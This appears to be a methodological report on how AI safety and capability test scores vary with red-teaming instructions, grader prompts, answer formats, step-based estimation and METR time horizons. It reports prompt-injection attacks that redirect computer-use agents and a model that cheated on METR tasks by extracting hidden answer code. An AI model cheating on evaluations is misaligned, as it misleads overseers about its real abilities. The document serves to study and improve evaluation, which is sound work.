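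Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied specificity on purpose. They gave an attacking model instructions that named a broad domain of harm (such as physical harm), a subdomain (loss of life) or one specific harm within the subdomain. The attacker then wrote and refined prompts against five open models, which produced 20,812 usable answers. The overall success rates were 18.3%, 16.1% and 17.3%, but the domains differed:

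| Domain of harm | Domain only | Subdomain | Specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The target model also mattered. For GLM-5.2, the largest model, the success rate on physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad instruction to about 5% with either narrower instruction. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals that broad prompts avoid.

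The effect of specificity is highly significant in the study's statistical model (p < 0.001), but the evidence is weaker than the 20,812 answers suggest. The study tested only one subdomain and one specific harm in each domain, so the rise for psychological harm may be due to the particular harm chosen. The answers also came from only 45 sets of instructions, and the statistical model has no term for differences between individual sets. The study shows that the level of detail can raise or lower a score, but testers can't use it to predict which will happen for a new harm.

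The amount of detail in a harmless request can also affect safety scores. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer for a user, with instructions hidden on the screen to redirect it. With Qwen3.8-27B running the agent, the attack succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the user's instruction was generic and on 44.0% when it was specific. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the rates were 42.9% and 36.0%. A generic instruction probably leaves the agent more room to follow the hidden one.

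*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examines a different kind of detail, the circumstances of the person asking. The researchers collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model graded the safety of the advice on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for users with profiles that professionals had written to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

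The generic score, which rates safety for a typical person, was about 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable. The whole two-point drop therefore comes from rating safety for a specific user instead of a typical person.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the prompt and collected new answers. To reduce the effect of any single phrasing, they wrote each set of facts in five ways. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below those from the grader that didn't see the profile. Scores for the other groups hardly changed.

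Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that users said they would be most likely to share, made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the choice of facts doesn't matter, because the two lists of five shared 4.5 facts on average for health and 3.75 for finance. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the grader against human experts, and they trust the direction of the effect more than its size. That seems right, because a grader given details of debts and illnesses may mark advice down whether or not it is dangerous.

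### Finer hazard categories

A tester can also add detail after the test by dividing the items into narrower categories of harm. The overall score stays the same, but each category's score estimates a separate failure rate from only a share of the items. Splitting a test into C equal categories makes each category's confidence interval about √C times as wide as the whole test's. The table shows this for 200 items with a 20% failure rate in every category, using Wilson intervals.

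| Categories | Items in each | 95% interval for one category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15% to 26% |
| 4 | 50 | 11% to 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 8% to 42% |
| 20 | 10 | 6% to 51% |

With 20 categories, the profile of strengths and weaknesses would be mostly noise. If the true failure rate were 20% in every category, there would be a 49% chance that at least half the items failed in some category and a 90% chance that another had no failures. A developer might then spend months on the first category and neglect the second. Zhou and colleagues used 370 requests in only four categories, but a 15% failure rate would still have a margin of error of about 4 points for the whole set and 8 points for the smallest category, which has 70 requests.

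Keeping the original precision in each of C categories takes C times as many items. Testers who can't write that many should choose a few categories before they see the results.

The division into categories can even change the overall score if the tester averages the categories instead of the items. If a model fails 10% of fraud items and 2% of violence items, the average of the two categories is 6%. If the tester splits fraud into three kinds, each with a 10% failure rate, the average of the four categories is 8%, though the model's answers are the same.

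## Answer format and grading instructions

Grading instructions can change a score even when the model's answers stay the same. When a language model grades the answers, its prompt defines what counts as a failure and lists the verdicts it can give. Testers also decide whether the tested model picks from a list of answers or writes its own, which can change both its answers and how they are graded.

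### Rewording the grader's prompt

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the grader's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer with each of 12 prompts. All the prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the grader to split an answer into claims and assess each one (itemised grading), and half asked for one overall judgement (holistic grading). Half of each type also gave the grader an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of these four combinations, using different wording.

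DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7):

| Type of grading prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised, persona | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Itemised, no persona | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Holistic, persona | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Holistic, no persona | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

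The swing was 18.6 points for GLM-5, 17.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (which was grading its own answers), 13.8 for Kimi K2.5, 4.2 for MiniMax M2 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

Zhang found that rewording mattered more than the choice between itemised and holistic grading. Rewording moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points, while switching from itemised to holistic grading raised the average rate across all models only from 10.7% to 13.6%. This comparison somewhat favours rewording, because it sets the largest gap among three wordings against a gap between two averages. But splitting the variance of the 12 DeepSeek rates gives a similar result, with about 79% between wordings of the same type of prompt and about 18% between itemised and holistic grading.

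Most of the rewording effect comes from the third wording, which gave the highest rate in every row. Without that wording, switching from itemised to holistic grading raises DeepSeek's rate by about 9 points, and switching from the second wording to the first raises it by about 6. The result therefore depends on one set of wordings, though neither effect is small.

In the last row, DeepSeek's failure rate was 20.3% with the second prompt, which began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% with the third, which began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". It would have been hard to predict that the third wording was stricter.

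The amount of variation also depended on the type of harm. Averaged over the six models, the failure rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright could therefore account for nearly 10 of the roughly 12 points of variation in the average across all requests. Graders can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Smaller variations still matter where failures are rare. The failure rate for chemical and biological requests averaged 5.5% and varied by 4.3 points.

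DeepSeek had the highest failure rate with each of the 12 prompts, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes changed. When Zhang spread the prompts across three grading models in a second experiment, average agreement between pairs of prompts fell from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.47. Each grading model used different prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the models.

The main experiment left out the 4.6% of verdicts that the software couldn't read. These are unlikely to explain a 24-point swing, since they made up at most 5.4% of the verdicts for any prompt. The appendix's check on them lists a swing of 6.4 points for GLM-5 instead of 18.6 and seems to use data from the second experiment, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang had no human labels, so the results show that verdicts differ between prompts but not which prompt gives the right ones.

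### Multiple choice and open questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared two answer formats on the same questions. Five models answered 220 items from five benchmarks, once with a list of options and once in their own words. Each model did this with a single call and again by combining three separate answers, for a total of 4,400 responses. Three of the benchmarks measure safety: BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and the third for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The other two are controls that test knowledge. Scores here are the share of safe or correct answers, so higher is better.

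| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Models scored higher on safety but lower on knowledge when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from a list. The format also changed which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open answers. With 70 items, each of these rates has a standard error of up to about 6 points. One possible explanation for the lower multiple-choice scores is that the list includes a flattering answer the model might not have written itself.

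A program extracted the chosen option from each multiple-choice answer, while Gemini 3 Flash graded the open answers, so part of the difference between formats may come from lenient grading. The MMLU result makes it unlikely that the grader was lenient on every benchmark, but each benchmark had its own grading instructions, and some may have been more lenient than others. Another language model audited the grading of 30 open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts. By the rule of three, though, that result is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, twice the BBQ difference.

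The controls are also weak. The 95% interval for the ten questions about AI runs from −16 to +15 points, which is too wide to show that format has no effect on factual recall. Three MMLU questions referred to options that the open version didn't include, and removing them reduces the multiple-choice advantage in single calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

The BBQ result has changed since the study first appeared. In a February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a difference of 16.2 points between the open-ended and multiple-choice scores, more than three times the current figure. The open-ended score was 99.2% both times, but the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. The same post describes how a bug in the program that extracts answer letters had created a false 48-point gap on another benchmark.

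Gringras ran the format experiment to explain a result from a larger one, in which six models gave 60,112 graded answers, either directly or through a scaffold (software that organises a model's work into several steps). The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with a loop of reasoning and simple tools, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. The rate fell to 68.6% with "map-reduce", where the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

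Map-reduce unintentionally changed the format because the separate calls almost never received the list of options, although the final call did. On 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The restored prompts also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may explain part of the recovery.

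A lower score on BBQ doesn't always mean more bias, either. When Gringras told six models to check their answers rigorously for bias, accuracy fell for all of them, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Most of the loss came from questions where the passage contained the answer. The models became more cautious on these questions and said the answer was unknown 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%, which BBQ counts as an error.

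The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The benchmark figure is unsurprising, because the benchmarks define safety differently and vary in difficulty. When asked directly, models gave safe answers on 91% of BBQ items and 34% of sycophancy items. The scaffold figure understates how much scaffolds matter for particular models, because opposite effects cancel out in the average. On sycophancy, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

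Gringras also tested whether a single overall safety score would be reliable, using the generalizability coefficient, a statistic from educational testing. It estimates how consistently an average score would separate the models if the test used other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The February estimate was 0.000, from which Gringras concluded that no overall score from these data was reliable at all. The current interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes values that would make the score useless and values that would make it good. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell, and Gringras now advises against basing a decision to release a model on a single overall score.

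### Why more items don't remove grader bias

Suppose a model truly fails on 20% of requests. The grader catches 85% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless answers, so the expected score is

$$0.20 \times 0.85 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.25$$

The score is therefore 5 points too high on average. The number of items doesn't appear in this calculation, so adding items can't change the bias. With one attempt per item, only the standard error shrinks:

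| Items | Standard error | Grader bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 points | 5.0 points | 5.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two errors. The usual 95% interval contains the true rate in about two-thirds of tests with 200 items, but in fewer than one in a thousand tests with 2,000 items, because the interval is much narrower.

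Gringras used both a keyword rule and a language-model grader to classify 11,622 answers from the benchmark that measures whether models refuse the right requests. The two methods had low agreement (a kappa of 0.35), and using the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points under the keyword rule but rose by 3.6 points under the language-model grader.

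Comparing two models with the same grader removes some of the bias, but only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on both. In the example above, a true gap of 10 points would then be measured as 7.5, because the grader flags 85% of the extra failures but would have flagged 10% of those answers even if they had been safe.

To correct the bias, a tester can have people label a sample of the answers, estimate the grader's two error rates, and solve the equation for the true rate: (25 − 10)/(85 − 10) = 20%. Without human labels, the tester can at least grade the saved answers with several prompts, which doesn't require running the tested model again. Zhang suggests reporting the range of scores this produces. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of any one prompt's wording, but not the effect of a mistake the grader makes with every prompt.

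### Pass/fail, severity scales and item-specific rubrics

Pass/fail grading counts an answer that barely fails the same as the worst possible answer. A severity scale can separate the two, and *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured what such a scale adds in an audit of sycophancy. Eight versions of Google's Gemini answered 350 prompts under three sets of system instructions, giving 8,830 responses. The main grader, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the eight, so it also scored its own responses. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. A response passed if its refusal score showed that the model had declined or redirected the request.

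The pass/fail verdict explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores. Even the full refusal scale could have explained no more than 35%, so the coarseness of the verdict accounts for little of the unexplained variance. Refusing and flattering are different behaviours. For example, when a user claimed to have invented a colour and asked for praise, the model compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci. The response got the maximum sycophancy score but passed because there was nothing harmful to refuse.

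A comparison of two system instructions shows more clearly what the scale adds. One told the model plainly to correct false premises, and the other made it follow a long reasoning procedure first. The pass rates were almost identical, at 99.9% and 99.4%, but average sycophancy was 1.16 with the plain instruction and 1.42 with the procedure. The ordinary formula puts the gap in pass rates at about 3 standard errors and the gap in sycophancy at about 16, though it overstates both because the same 350 prompts recur throughout. Even so, the difference is clear on the scale and almost missed by pass/fail grading. Part of the scale's advantage comes from scoring sycophancy itself instead of refusal.

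Finer scales make it harder for graders to agree. Five people rated 73 of the responses, and the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.52 for pass/fail and 0.21 for the five-point scale. (Keough also reports 0.58 for pass/fail, which leaves out one pair.) If this is the ordinary form of kappa, it counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 1 and 5, which makes agreement on the five-point scale look worse than it is. The sample also favoured responses that the automated grader had scored inconsistently. Keough was one of the raters and three others were family members, so the study is weak evidence about agreement among trained, independent graders.

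Language models had similar trouble in the middle of the scale. Four of them scored 1,200 responses, and the gap between the highest and lowest average score for a response was typically 0.14 points for clean responses, 1.66 for moderately sycophantic ones and 0.63 for severely sycophantic ones. The rubric described only scores of 1, 3 and 5, and each model gave a 2 or a 4 on at most 3.3% of its sycophancy votes.

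Some of the disagreement between graders was a steady offset. In one batch, the main grader scored responses about half a point higher than DeepSeek V3 did for each of the three Gemini generations. An offset like this cancels when the same grader compares two generations, but it would matter a great deal for a rule such as "release the model if its average is below 2". Repeated votes from one grader don't reveal it. About half of the noise in the votes came from differences between graders, and taking the best of three votes from a single grader doesn't reduce that half.

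Testers can also write a separate rubric for each item. For a copyright request, the rubric might set how many consecutive words of the original count as a failure. For the invented colour, a response might fail if it calls the idea a breakthrough. The verdict is still pass or fail, but the criterion fits the request and leaves the grader less to interpret, which should improve agreement without a finer scale.

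Writing a separate rubric for each item also changes how errors add up. An unclear phrase in a shared grading prompt affects every item in the same direction, so adding items doesn't reduce the error. If 200 rubrics have unrelated flaws, and each flaw raises or lowers its item's failure rate by 20 points, the average moves by only about 20/√200, or 1.4 points. The flaws are related if one overly strict writer produces all 200 rubrics, because they will probably all be too strict, and the average will keep that bias.

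Item-specific rubrics take more work because someone has to write and check one for every new request. They also make severity harder to compare across items, since a 3 on one rubric may describe something much more dangerous than a 3 on another. A tester who wants to average severity scores needs a common definition of each level as well as the details for each item.

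## Splitting capability tests into steps

Many dangerous-capability tests avoid the grading problems described above because a program can check whether the model completed the task. Their main weakness is that they contain few tasks and testers run each one only a few times.

### Why the numbers are small

A new item in a jailbreak test is a sentence or two of text, and each attempt takes seconds. For a long capability task, someone has to build a working computer environment, confirm that the task can be solved, and often pay professionals to attempt it so that their times can be compared with the model's. A single run may take hours.

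METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. These would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs by hand. Testing before a release can be much more limited. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days of access and used five tasks.

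The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, which it calls cyber ranges, are longer still. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the institute gave most models up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. No model had more than ten runs at that budget, and several had only five.

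### What ten runs can show

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed the whole range in 3 of its 10 runs, and no earlier model had completed it at all. The institute then tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 runs according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The exact intervals for these counts are very wide:

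| Complete runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same success rate, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% would require about 42 runs of each version. Even the gap between 3 of 10 and the 0 of 10 scored by Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, would arise by chance about 21% of the time.

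The newer version is probably better, but some of the evidence for that has to come from other results. It was also the first model to complete the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

All ten runs are also attempts at a single item, so these intervals describe only one simulated network.

Counting steps lets testers compare models when complete runs are rare. No model tested before Mythos Preview completed a full run, but Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Counting steps also let UK AISI plot the average against the number of tokens used, which showed that models were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit.

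The step averages are somewhat better evidence of a difference between the two models than the completion counts. Three of Mythos Preview's runs reached all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. That spread alone gives Mythos Preview's average a standard error of at least 2.2 steps. The six-step gap between the models' averages is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors, and about 1.9 if Opus 4.6's runs varied as much.

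If the steps of a task have to be done in order, ten runs of 32 steps give a sample size of ten rather than 320, because a run that stops at step 16 also fails the next 16. The steps may also differ in difficulty, yet each adds the same amount to the score. Dividing an easy part of the task into more steps would therefore raise the average without any change in what the model did.

An early obstacle can also hide a model's ability on later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", which is meant to test attacks on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. UK AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness on industrial systems. To test that ability, a tester would have to start the model past the obstacle.

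### Estimating the whole from its parts

Phuong and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a way of estimating success rates too low to observe. Their milestone method divides a task into ordered steps, starts the model at the beginning of each step as if it had completed all the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

$$P(\text{whole task}) = P(\text{step 1}) \times P(\text{step 2} \mid \text{step 1 done}) \times \dots$$

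Suppose a task has ten steps and the model passes each one half the time. The probability of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A tester who made 200 complete runs would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.5%, about 15 times the true rate.

If the tester instead makes 20 attempts at each step, the total is again 200 attempts, but each covers only one step. For a step with success probability p and n attempts, the estimated success rate has a squared relative error of (1 − p)/(np), which here is 1/20. When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add, so the total is 10/20 and the relative error is about 70% (the exact figure is 79%). The estimate will usually be within a factor of four of the truth, or between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 250.

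The milestone estimate is imprecise, but 200 complete runs are even less precise, with a relative error of 226%. It would take about 1,600 complete runs to match the milestone estimate. With 200 attempts at each step, the milestone estimate's relative error falls to about 22%.

### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

The formula is exact if every successful run passes through all the steps in the stated order and the tester's starting points are typical of the states the model would reach on its own. If either condition fails, the estimate is biased.

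If the model in the ten-step example also has a 2% chance of finding a shortcut that avoids most of the steps, its true success rate is about 2.1%, roughly 20 times the milestone estimate.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how much this matters. They had GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempt ten multi-step tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The tasks involved logic, mathematics and running code, and were meant to be highly sequential, which favours the milestone method. The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, then checked whether the success rate in the complete runs fell inside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval.

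They graded the complete runs in two ways. When a run had to get every intermediate answer right in the right order to count as a success, the success rate fell outside the interval for one of ten tasks, which could easily be chance. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the model. Only the first rule forced the model to follow the milestones, which suggests that the estimates were poor under the second because the model could take another route.

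Højmark and colleagues also proved that the milestone estimate has no more variance than the estimate from complete runs when each milestone gets as many attempts as there are complete runs. The method reduces noise but adds bias, and in these tests the bias made models look less capable than they were. Ten harmless tasks aren't enough to establish how large the bias would be on a cyber range, but the researchers expected it to grow with complexity, because more complex tasks can usually be solved in more ways.

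The other condition can fail if success at one step predicts success at the next. Suppose the ten-step model settles on a good approach in half of its runs and passes each step 90% of the time. In the other half, it settles on a bad approach and passes each step 10% of the time. A tester who tries each step separately in fresh runs will measure a 50% pass rate for every step and again multiply to get 0.1%. But the model completes the whole task in 17% of runs, nearly always with the good approach.

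Starting each step from the model's own earlier work, as Højmark and colleagues did, can solve this problem. Runs that reach the second step mostly use the good approach, so the measured rates would be 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and close to 90% for the rest, and their product is the correct 17%. However, a tester needs some successful runs at each step to continue from. Where there are none, a person has to prepare the starting point. This may cause an error in the opposite direction, because a careful expert's work is probably easier to build on than the model's own.

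### Estimates with expert help

Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for steps that the model doesn't pass by itself. At each point, the model generates several possible next actions, the tester sorts them by how probable the model considers them, and an expert picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, that step contributes a factor of

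$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

to the estimated success rate. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received.

But the factor is only 1/2 when the expert picks the first action. A model that made the right choice at all ten steps of a task without help would therefore get an estimated success rate of 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low for every task and correlated little with the true rates. They attribute this to the formula, which doesn't use the probability that the model would have chosen the action itself. The method can still show that a model can complete a task with help, but its percentage is not a usable success rate.

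### What a failed attempt costs

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what a test with no successes at any step implies for an attacker who keeps trying. They reanalysed a four-step task from Phuong and colleagues in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at every step. If the true success rate were the same at each step, the 40 failures would be compatible with rates up to 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence.

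The risk over many attempts depends on what happens after a failure. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the record then supports a 1% upper limit on the chance of completing the task for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

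When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if failures erase all progress, but multiplies it by 16 if they erase none. A tester therefore needs to know whether a failed step in a real attack would alert someone and force the attacker to start again.

These limits assume that the model's success rates in use never exceed those measured in the test, whatever happened earlier. Shared causes can break this assumption. In one extreme example from the paper, a single hidden factor decides whether every attempt succeeds, so a two-step task is as likely to succeed as either step alone. The analysis ran no new models, so it shows how much depends on these assumptions but not how often they hold.

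### METR's time horizon

To deal with the shortage of long tasks, METR instead tests models on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve through the results, so that performance on shorter tasks contributes to an estimate for longer ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting score, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Length means how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model works.

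The probability that a model completes a task of length t is modelled as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR fits h and β separately for each model, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6 and therefore a shallow curve. The curve predicts success rates of 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. If the true rate on 12-hour tasks were 40% instead of 50%, and the steepness stayed the same, the 50% horizon would be about 6 hours, half the estimate.

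A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on about another third. The precision of the horizon therefore depends mostly on which tasks are in the suite.

Long tasks are the scarcest. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) says the whole suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with none longer than 30 hours. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *how to game the metr plot*, noted that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025.

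METR calculates its intervals by resampling task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, so the intervals include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is especially uncertain because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

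### How the analysis changes the horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable changes, and the results for Opus 4.6 show how far the estimate can move with no new runs:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
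|---|---|
| METR's corrected model | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Estimated correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the task-length correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results surprisingly produced a lower horizon. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the software fits a shallower curve to make those failures less improbable, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make a model seem better at long ones.

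The task-length correction accounts for errors in the human times. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, METR uses researchers' guesses, which it estimates are usually within a factor of four. METR is likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. It stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

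Removing the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon by 40%, mainly because of four optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

All of these figures lie inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. But most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, which suggests that the published estimates are more likely too high than too low. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

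### Models at the edge of the suite

When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The UK institute had the same problem with that model. It measures cyber horizons at an 80% success rate, and only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Like a jailbreak test with no failures, such results limit the estimate on only one side. They give a useful lower limit on the horizon but almost no upper limit, because the curve never falls to 80% within the range of the tasks.

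UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the largest budget on its cyber ranges, because success rates would otherwise be too high to fit a curve and measure the horizon. Scores under this limit can be compared over time but, as the institute says, they understate what models can do with a larger budget.

Cheating has an even larger effect than any of the modelling choices. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reports that this OpenAI model exploited faults in the test environment, or broke the rules of the task, more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

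| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

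The rows differ because each measures something different, not because of sampling error. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the task honestly, which may understate its ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model got a passing result by any means. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

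METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

METR has since extended its tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on capabilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Tasks like this extend the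 range of the test, but a program can't check the results, so the scores again depend on people's judgement.

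## Checks that a score has settled

A convergence check tests whether a score, or a ranking of models, stops changing as more data are added. It can only detect errors that come from something it varies. Ten runs of a cyber range are clearly too few to settle a score. A jailbreak score from 200 items is easier to misjudge, because a tester can resample those items in many ways and get nearly the same number each time.

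| Check | What the tester varies | What the tester computes | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling curve | Number of items drawn from the existing list | Typical distance from the full list's score | A subset reproduces the full list |
| Bootstrap interval width | The existing items, redrawn with replacement | Width of the middle 95% of scores | Error from the choice of items is small, if items are independent |
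| Rank correlation | Which items each subsample contains | Agreement between the orders of the models | These particular models are far enough apart to rank |
| Leaving one out | Source or category of items | Score or ranking without it | No single source determines the result |
| Fresh items | The items and who wrote them | Gap between the old score and the new one | The score isn't peculiar to one list |
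| Held-out prediction | Sample size, using new items | Share of predictions that fall inside their stated intervals | The error bars are about the right width |
| Equivalence test | Any one part of the test | Interval for the gap, compared with a fixed margin | The gap is too small to matter |

### Why subsampling curves always flatten

To draw a subsampling curve, a tester with N items picks n of them at random, computes the score, repeats this many times, and plots how far these scores typically differ from the score on all N. The curve drops towards zero as n grows, and the tester concludes that N items are enough.

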